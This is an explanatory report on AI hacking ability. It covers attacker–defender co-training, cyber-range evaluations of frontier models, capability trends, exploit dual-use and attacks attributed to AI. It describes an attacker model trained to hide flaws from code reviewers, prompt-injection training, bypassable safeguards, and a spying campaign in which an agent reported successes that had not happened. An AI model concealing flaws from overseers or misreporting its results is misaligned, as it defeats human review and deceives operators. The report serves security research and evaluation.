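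### Attackers and defenders that train together

Practice stayed hard for Wei and colleagues' bug-planter and repairer because the two improved together. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) applied this idea to security.

Their attacker receives working software, a programming task, and the place and type of a flaw to introduce. It must complete the task while hiding the flaw. A defender then reviews the change and judges whether it is safe. The attacker also writes some harmless changes, so the defender can't succeed by rejecting everything, or by recognising code that a model wrote. In its simplest form, the attacker's reward is:

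reward = validity × (1 − detection)

Validity is 1 if the software runs, passes its tests and does the requested task, and if a real exploit confirms the flaw in an isolated container. Otherwise it is 0. Detection is the average probability that four defenders assign to the correct verdict. If they give an average probability of 20% that a working flaw is present, the attacker earns 0.8. If the exploit fails, the attacker earns nothing.

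This is closer to a board game than most self-play in language models is, because the attacker gains and the defender loses when the defender misses a hidden flaw. But the attacker also has to write software that works, so it isn't a pure contest. Pahwa and colleagues keep four versions of each side and regularly replace the weakest, because a single pair tended to settle on one strategy and stop learning.

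The attacker's evasion score against the defenders' original version rose from 0.19 to 0.37 on a scale of 0 to 1. Its score against the current defenders stayed low, averaging 0.14, because they were improving too.

The defender's score was the average of the share of flawed changes it caught and the share of harmless changes it passed, so guessing would score 50%. On the application used in training, a defender with 7 billion weights improved from 61.4% to 87.0%. On four applications it had never seen, it improved from 55.9% to 64.8%, while the same model trained only on fixed security examples reached 59.3%. A defender that practised against an attacker that never changed reached 60.8%, so most of the advantage over fixed examples came from having an opponent that adapted.

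A second defender, with 9 billion weights, searched whole software projects for flaws described in 172 real security notices. It found 23 of them, while the untrained model found 7, but it found only one of the 31 hardest. In ordinary use, if one change in 20 were flawed, about 69% of the smaller defender's alerts would be false alarms.

*GPT-Red* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training opponents together on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds an agent text intended to redirect it. The study trained an attacker model alongside several defenders. Defenders that faced this attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those that faced fixed attackers, even when the fixed attackers could test and refine their attempts. When only the attacker learned, it became good mainly against the defender it had practised on.

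The attacker in *Peer Pressure* learns to conceal a known kind of flaw in a given place and never has to find a vulnerability, so these results fall well short of showing that two agents can teach each other to break into a company's network. According to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attackers and defenders that learned together through RL had previously trained only in abstract simulations with a fixed set of moves, and their skills did not transfer to real infrastructure. *Peer Pressure* is more realistic because it runs real applications, but it does not use a live network. Concealment is still a worrying skill for agents to practise, because people also rely on code review to oversee what agents write.

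### Whether frontier models learn to hack by design

These experiments show that developers can train hacking skill on purpose, but not whether the strongest models became skilled that way. That question came up with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release publicly, partly because of its hacking skill.

Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* says that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and attributes its hacking capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. If a developer included some security exercises in a large set of programming tasks without aiming to produce a hacker, the first claim could still be true, but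 the second would be false.

Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group, takes the opposite view, that developers built such skill deliberately. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a researcher's blog post, suggests more specifically that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to go through serious RL on cyberattacks, and that most of its improvement came from that training. The post presents this as a suspicion based on how well such tasks suit RL, not on inside knowledge of how the model was trained.

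Some evidence fits Anthropic's account. Finding a vulnerability is much like finding any other bug, and Mythos Preview also improved at general computer work. Digital Watch reports that it scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line and system administration skills, 16.6 points above Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. A model that gains that much general skill could be expected to hack better too.

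It is also plausible that Anthropic deliberately trained its model in cybersecurity, because at least one other developer openly does this. Xiaomi lists cybersecurity as a main area of RL for *MiMo-V2.6*, alongside programming, office work and visual design. This shows that the method is practical for a large model, though not that Anthropic used it.

*Cyber-Zero* tests more directly whether programming skill carries over to hacking. Zhuo and colleagues gave hacking challenges to two models that other researchers had trained specifically for software engineering. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, solved 12.7%, while a general model of the same family and size solved 23.2%. The smaller model solved none. After training on Cyber-Zero's records, the larger model solved 26.3% and the smaller one 16.7%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that programming skill does not transfer to hacking,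 but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. They found that the smaller model often failed even to follow instructions, a sign that its training had been too specialised. A frontier model with broad training may not have this weakness.

Comparisons between released models don't settle whether hacking skill comes from targeted training or general progress either. The UK government's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. A new kind of training could explain the step, but so could an unusually large general improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If two companies reach a similar level, the skill may come with general progress, or both companies may be training for it.

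### What would settle the question

Training records would be the most direct evidence, because they would show which exercises a model practised on, how often, and what earned a reward. An outside auditor would need to read the exercises themselves, because their labels could be misleading. For instance, a developer might reasonably label an exercise in reproducing a known flaw as debugging, defence or attack.

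Developers also save copies of a model during training. Testing these copies could show whether hacking skill rose steadily along with programming skill or jumped once security exercises began. A controlled experiment would be better still. A developer could train one copy of a partly trained model on hacking exercises and another on ordinary programming tasks, using the same amount of computing for both. The difference between their hacking scores would measure what the hacking exercises added, and the second copy's score would show how much hacking skill comes with programming alone.

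Outsiders without such access can look for uneven results. A model that practised particular kinds of attack should be better at those than at unfamiliar ones of similar difficulty. But training on a wide enough range of exercises would leave no such gap, so the lack of one would not rule out deliberate training.

### Whether a developer can leave the skill out

If hacking skill comes mainly with programming skill, a developer cannot simply leave it out. The developer would have to accept an agent that is worse at programming, try to remove the hacking skill afterwards without damaging other skills, or control who can use the agent and for what. Every developer of a strong coding agent would also need to test it for hacking skill, even if they never intended to train that skill.

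If the skill comes mainly from hacking exercises, a developer could drop them and still offer a model that programs well. Regulators could then ask companies what their models had practised on, and hold them responsible for the choice. If the two sources both contribute, as they may, dropping the exercises would make a model worse at hacking without making it harmless.

Leaving hacking skill out of a model protects less when the developer publishes its weights, because others can continue the training. Zhuo and colleagues used 486 records to raise the score of a model with 32 billion weights by almost half, and Muzsai and colleagues trained a smaller model on a single processor. Neither team produced an expert hacker, but both started from models that anyone can download.

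## How good agents now are at hacking

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network that engineers had hardened against attack. Nobody helped the models, and the testers had not planted a way in. In April, the best model AISI had tested by then finished an easier network in only three of ten attempts.

Neither network had people defending it, so the results show only what an agent can do without that opposition. Other tests measure narrower skills, or how much more a person can do with an agent's help.

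### Single exercises and exploits

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in 2023 and about 50% of the time in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the British science ministry. Expert tasks can require up to ten years of experience, and no model completed one before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

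An agent that scores well on single exercises may still fail to carry out a whole attack. If an attack required five expert tasks in a row, an agent with a 73% success rate and one try at each task would complete the attack about one time in five.

Exploit-writing benchmarks test whether an agent can turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code on web pages, and gives partial credit for progress toward each exploit. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

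OpenAI ran its own stricter test on V8 and Chrome flaws that became public between June and August 2026. To succeed, a model had to run code of the attacker's choice on the target computer. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model at a quarter of Astra's price, reached 50.5%. By November, a cheap model was therefore better at this skill than the most expensive model had been in September, when the skill was new.

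Finding an unknown flaw is a separate skill. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, measures it on real software and hardware with a suite called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
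| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and the newer one did better on hard than on medium, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for an agent. GPT-6.2 Astra later found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But it did not break into any fully protected target, and Infobae reports that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

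OpenAI also trained a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classed as high severity. They also used it to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla's classification gives the Firefox figure some outside support, but neither total shows how many attempts failed or how much the researchers helped.

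### The Last Ones

A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine its skills over a long operation. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

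Counting completed steps overstates progress if the later steps take longer. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, points to the best Opus 4.6 run in an accompanying AISI paper. It completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total, but the paper's estimate is that those steps would take a person only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole exercise, or 43%. The run took around 10 hours and cost about $80. Estimates of human time are uncertain even for a single exercise, as the difference between 14 and 20 hours shows.

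The network was an easy target in some respects because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gave it access, but said it couldn't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview also failed on Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the network's ordinary computers, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts in May and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

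Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 26% to 88% for six in ten, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. Models from two companies finished The Last Ones within weeks of each other, which is better evidence that the skill was spreading.

Researchers outside government see similar abilities. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, presents an open set of cyber ranges that other researchers can use to repeat the measurements. Frontier systems completed a substantial share of the tasks, which included exploiting real flaws in web software and moving through networks built to resemble a company's. They also found vulnerabilities that the designers had not included.

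### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. Its computers have automated protection, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted.

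AISI's earlier ranges had a built-in route to the goal. Zero Energy did not, so an agent had to find weaknesses that the designers hadn't put there. The agent started with access to the network but no login, and had to recover a stored form of an administrator's password that would give it control of the research area. AISI told the agent only this goal.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

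Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives the figures from AISI's technical report. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429 per solution. Both models had perfect scores, but the newer one was almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

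Those costs are lower than the price list might suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, but the median run averaged about $2.30 per million. This is probably because an agent rereads the same text at almost every step, and OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million for text it has stored. Estimates that overlook this can be far too high. After the April test, one commentator put each Mythos Preview attempt at $12,500 by pricing all 100 million tokens as newly written text. Crosley calls that a ceiling in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* and notes that AISI later gave a cost of roughly $85 for a run of that length on an Opus 4 model.

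The models also worked in ways AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They may have done some of this because Zero Energy required it, since an agent that can follow a planted route has less need for original research. The jump from no successes to success on every attempt may also exaggerate the difference in skill, because small gains in reliability at each step multiply over a long task.

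### How much Zero Energy reveals about real networks

A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI had planned. It let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. They still had no login, but they were in the position of an intruder already inside, which security specialists call assumed compromise. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could break in from the internet.

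That limit matters less if attackers can get inside some other way. Bowley notes that the most common and successful attacks target people rather than rely on technical sophistication, and cites the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Co-op and M&S and the carmaker JLR. An attacker could get in by tricking an employee, then leave the rest of the attack to an agent.

AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections that isolate sensitive data such as passwords, because those protections didn't work well in the simulation. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models' safeguards were off too, so the test measured what the models could do rather than what OpenAI would let a customer do with them.

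The test's biggest omission was a security team to watch for alerts and respond to them, although automated protection ran on the computers. A 15-hour run would give a real team time to notice the intruder and cut it off. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team or reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

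In other ways, a real network may be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no old, neglected machines and no real users who might reuse a password or open a malicious file. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The range also left out the cloud services that most organisations rely on to manage logins, which could make an attack easier or harder.

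AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do, partly because of the new behavior it saw and partly because better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve performance. This is a good argument for networks like Zero Energy, because every completed run succeeded and the test didn't reach the models' limit. The result isn't a lower bound on success against a defended company, because a security team, which the test lacked, could stop an attack that would otherwise succeed. Mathur reports that AISI plans stronger isolation between parts of the network in its next version, and separate tests that start outside and inside it. These changes would correct the router mistake, but they wouldn't show how agents do against human defenders.

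### How fast the skill is growing

Researchers often measure progress with a time horizon, which expresses an agent's skill as the length of task it can complete. They estimate how long human experts need for each of many tasks, record which ones the agent solves, and fit a curve to the results. A common form of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and b controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of three hours and b equal to 1, the agent would solve a one-hour task 75% of the time and a nine-hour task 25% of the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the agent works.

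The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, that tested ten professional security experts. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about three hours with up to two million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how AISI's own estimates, based on its narrow cyber tasks, have changed. The last column below converts each doubling time into yearly growth.

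| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either AISI trend predicted. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether these results marked a new, faster trend. The Zero Energy result also suggests faster progress, though AISI has not converted it into a time horizon. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI said progress in 2026 exceeded its forecasts, even though AISI kept raising them during the year.

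The rate of growth is more certain than the length of the horizon. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, used the same general method in June 2025 and found a doubling time of about five months, close to Lyptus's later figure. But he put the best models' horizon at only six minutes. Growing from six minutes to the three hours measured for Opus 4.6 takes almost five doublings, or about two years at his rate, yet Opus 4.6 came out only eight months later. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the two studies chose tasks, timed people and ran the agents. Peters, for example, gave each agent a single attempt.

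Recent models succeeded more often and solved some tasks for the first time when the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular let them use 10 to 50 times more tokens than tests usually allow. Crosley reports that AISI also found the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months. A test with a small token budget can therefore miss skill that an attacker would get by paying for more tokens, and it misses more with each new model.

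### Who can use this skill

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, a threshold in the framework it uses to measure its models' risks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company released the model on 17 November 2026 to paying ChatGPT users, to developers and in its coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for customers' hardest projects. By default, the model refuses more high-risk requests than GPT-6 Astra did, and OpenAI accepts that these limits hinder some legitimate security research. GPT-6 Cyber has looser limits, but OpenAI offers it only to selected customers it has approved.

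What the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra thus depends on how hard its refusals are to bypass. In early tests, OpenAI found that the model was easier to talk into breaking its rules than GPT-6 Astra, and adjusted its limits in response. In December 2025, DSIT reported that the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed, but that finding a general method now took AISI's testers several hours, up from minutes.

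A developer has much less control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that such models trail frontier models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The open model used for the newer estimate matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long attacks in cyber ranges. Open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

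In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the newest frontier models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK institute and the US government's testing centre. It did better than earlier open models, however, and its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits.

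If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, one with skill similar to GPT-6 Astra's, released in September 2026, would arrive between January and April 2027. Haigh uses a lag of 4 to 6 months and also expects one during 2027. For an attack like the one on Zero Energy, the later end of the January to April range seems more plausible, because open models lag further behind on long operations.

### What people can do with an agent's help

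RAND, an American research organisation, ran a randomised trial between September 2025 and January 2026 to test how much AI models help people with hacking. An agent's own test scores don't show this, and AISI did not measure it in Zero Energy. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All the participants tried security challenges, including three complete attack chains.

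AI access made little statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models helped them more with getting started than with carrying out the attack.

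A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a real effect. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices would have had AI access and 39 would not. With completion rates near 50%, chance could shift the difference between two groups of that size by up to 22 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit. Refusals also held people back. Half of those with AI access met at least one, and 40% of that group had to follow up three or more times.

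In the second RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. People in the first study had up to eight hours and rarely solved the harder challenges. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions to Claude Code and stepped in only when a program hung.

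One reason for the difference is that the models were newer. Another is that the agent did the work itself. A novice with a chatbot has to understand its advice, type the commands, recognise what went wrong and describe it accurately, and a mistake at any step can end the attempt. Claude Code runs the commands and reads the errors directly, so the person's lack of skill matters much less. The two studies don't show how much each reason contributed, because RAND changed the model and the way of using it at the same time. Testing an older model in the agent software, or a newer one as a chatbot, would separate the two effects.

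The studies also measured different things. The first compared people with and without AI, while the second measured what an agent could do with minimal instructions from researchers. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same results, but they did not test this with novices. A novice might choose a bad target or stop at the first refusal. Nobody was defending the systems in the challenges, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders because AI may be helping defenders too.

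## Why the same hacking skill serves attackers and defenders

In October 2026, Linux developers fixed a flaw that could let a stranger take control of some servers over the internet without logging in. Xinyang Ge, who works at Anthropic, had reported it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) traces the flaw to Linux 4.4, released in 2016, and adds that Anthropic's model Claude wrote a working exploit for it. A criminal who had found the flaw first would have wanted the same exploit.

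### One flaw on two paths

Attackers and defenders both start by reading code for mistakes. Many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, so both then build an input that triggers the flaw and work out what it would let an intruder do. Defenders often write an exploit too, because it proves the flaw is serious. OpenAI did this on a large scale with Linux. Its system flagged 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and produced 948 exploits. The search cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 per exploit. Hackaday notes that Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, has paid $20,000 for a single exploit of this kind.

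Attack and defense begin to differ when somebody decides what to do with the exploit. A defender sends it to the software's maintainers, who write a fix, which in Ge's case changed only four lines. An attacker runs it on a computer without the owner's permission.

Once a repair is published, attackers can learn from it as well as defenders, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. The Linux developers released their repair in mid-October, but the repairs for Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still unfinished on 31 October. By early November, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had found about 2.1 million servers that might be open to the attack, and had noticed what looked like strangers scanning the internet for them. Hackaday had not yet seen mass exploitation.

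Researchers usually keep a new flaw secret for 90 days or, if a repair comes out sooner, for about 45 days after the repair, to give users time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this convention, which the company follows in its programme for finding flaws in important software. But secrecy helps only while nobody else finds the flaw. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen "a number of cases" in which AI tools identified a flaw and another researcher then found it independently. If different searchers tend to find the same flaws, each repair probably removes a flaw that attackers have found or would find, and a flaw that waits months for a repair is unlikely to stay secret.

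### Why a filter often cannot tell the paths apart

Suppose someone gives a model the code for a web shop's order page and asks for proof that a visitor could read other customers' addresses. The shop's programmer, a penetration tester and a thief might all ask this in the same words. They differ in whether the shop's owner has agreed and in what they will do with the answer, but the request contains neither fact. A user can claim to have permission, but the model usually can't check.

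In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on companies and government agencies. The group had presented the work as defensive testing by a legitimate security firm. It targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, but the agent's reports included some successes that hadn't happened, so the operators still needed to check its results.

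Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, closed the accounts and notified the organisations affected. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the data. A developer that studies an account's activity over several days has much more evidence of the user's purpose than a filter that reads one request. The purpose is sometimes clear from a single request, such as one for a ransom note, but often isn't when the request is for an exploit.

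Most people who ask for security help are probably not criminals, so a strict filter can refuse more legitimate users than attackers. If 10 of 1,000 requests for exploits came from attackers, a filter that stopped 90% of the attackers and wrongly refused 10% of everyone else would turn away 9 attackers and 99 legitimate users, and let one attacker through.

### The exposure window

How much harm a flaw can do depends partly on how long attackers can use it. For any one computer, this period is:

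exposure window = time until the owner installs the repair − time until an attacker has an exploit

Both times run from the day someone first finds the flaw. A hypothetical flaw could turn out in these three ways:

| Case | Attacker has an exploit | Owner installs the repair | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow repair | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 days |
| Fast repair | Day 1 | Day 2 | 1 day |
| Defender finds the flaw first | Day 40 | Day 30 | None |

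In the last case, the subtraction gives −10, because the repair is in place ten days before anyone can attack.

Suppose that, before AI, attackers needed 20 days to build an exploit and defenders needed 30 to repair the flaw, which left attackers a 10-day window. If AI cuts the exploit time to one day and changes nothing else, the window grows to 29 days. If AI instead halves both times, the window shrinks to 5 days. Once an exploit takes only a day, attackers can lengthen the window by at most one more day by working faster, while defenders who need 30 days can still shorten it by 29.

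However, a few neglected machines can add more total exposure to attack than many well-kept ones. If attackers have an exploit on day 1, nine computers repaired on day 2 are exposed for a combined nine days, while a tenth repaired on day 200 is exposed for 199 days. Some old systems stay exposed permanently because nobody maintains their software any more.

People who expect defenders to gain from AI assume that security fixes will come faster and reach nearly every machine, while those who expect attackers to gain assume that fixes will still be installed slowly and that old systems will stay connected.

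### Evidence that defenders gain

A flaw that developers repair before releasing the software has no exposure window. Mozilla found 271 flaws this way in version 150 of its Firefox browser, with help from Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with the older Opus 4.6.

Developers are also fixing far more flaws in software already in use. Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026, only one of which attackers were already exploiting, and that the company credited AI for the volume. By mid-November, Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026, while in 2025 it averaged around 100 a month.

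Attackers are known to use only a tiny share of software flaws. Of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, about 200 were on a list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cyber security agency. The list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and the newest flaws have had little time to be added. Still, it helps defenders decide what to fix first. When attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH, CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

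Some companies now release security updates more often. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Organisations fix flaws fastest in code they can change themselves. Users patched over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes.

Defenders can also use AI to catch intruders who get in despite repairs. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists detecting threats and automating the response, as well as making systems harder to break into. At a bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account.

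### Evidence that attackers gain

Project Glasswing also provides the best evidence that repair can fall far behind discovery. Anthropic helped about 50 partners search their own software and used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. In May, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted the resulting repairs. Garrity (2026) counted them again in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives his figures for November.

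| Date in 2026 | Suspected flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Listed as repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 |

The repair counts in the last column are too low. Garrity used Anthropic's public ledger, which showed 202 repairs in September, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it. But even if the true November figure were twice the one listed, maintainers would have repaired fewer than one in ten of the flaws reported to them.

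Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check findings, report them and write fixes. By October, it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Some maintainers asked it to slow down, while others asked for all the findings at once, and Anthropic sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked reports.

The quality of the findings is in dispute too. By May, security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity compared the ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by November. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities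 and confirmed six as low in severity. Large numbers of such reports can delay repairs to serious flaws by taking up maintainers' time.

After a fix is released, administrators still have to install it, and an untested fix can do damage. Microsoft's April update could make some Windows servers restart repeatedly, and the company had to issue an emergency fix. An administrator facing more than a thousand fixes in a month has to choose between leaving systems exposed and installing fixes with little testing.

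Attackers sometimes try to exploit a flaw before a repair is available. On 17 October, Amazon's decoy computers recorded an attempt to exploit a flaw in PHP, software that runs many websites. PHP's developers released the repair on 21 October, so even an owner who installed it immediately had been exposed for at least four days. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) describes a later campaign in which attackers took over 24 firewalls, including two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The firm that reported the campaign found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' computers, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

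### Attacks that officials attribute to AI

In late November 2026, a cyber attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. The department took several online services offline as a precaution and brought in 600 extra staff to answer phones, but regular payments continued. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that it was "an AI-enabled attack". LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that he based this on the speed and nature of the activity and on later investigations.

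His statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the government had not named the attackers or the AI tools, and ordinary automated tools can also work much faster than a person. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. The department had found no evidence that customers' data was lost, though investigators were still checking.

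The FBI has firmer evidence about ARTEX, an open-source program that directs several AI agents through a penetration test, because investigators examined copies that attackers were running. Its creator published it in July 2026 for authorised testing and withdrew it in October because criminals were abusing it, but copies still circulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intruders gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

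ARTEX users targeted government, among other sectors, but the FBI did not name any government department as breached. The FBI's largest figure is the more than 2,250 customers of a backup service whose systems attackers tried to sign in to. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that these were attempts, not confirmed breaches.

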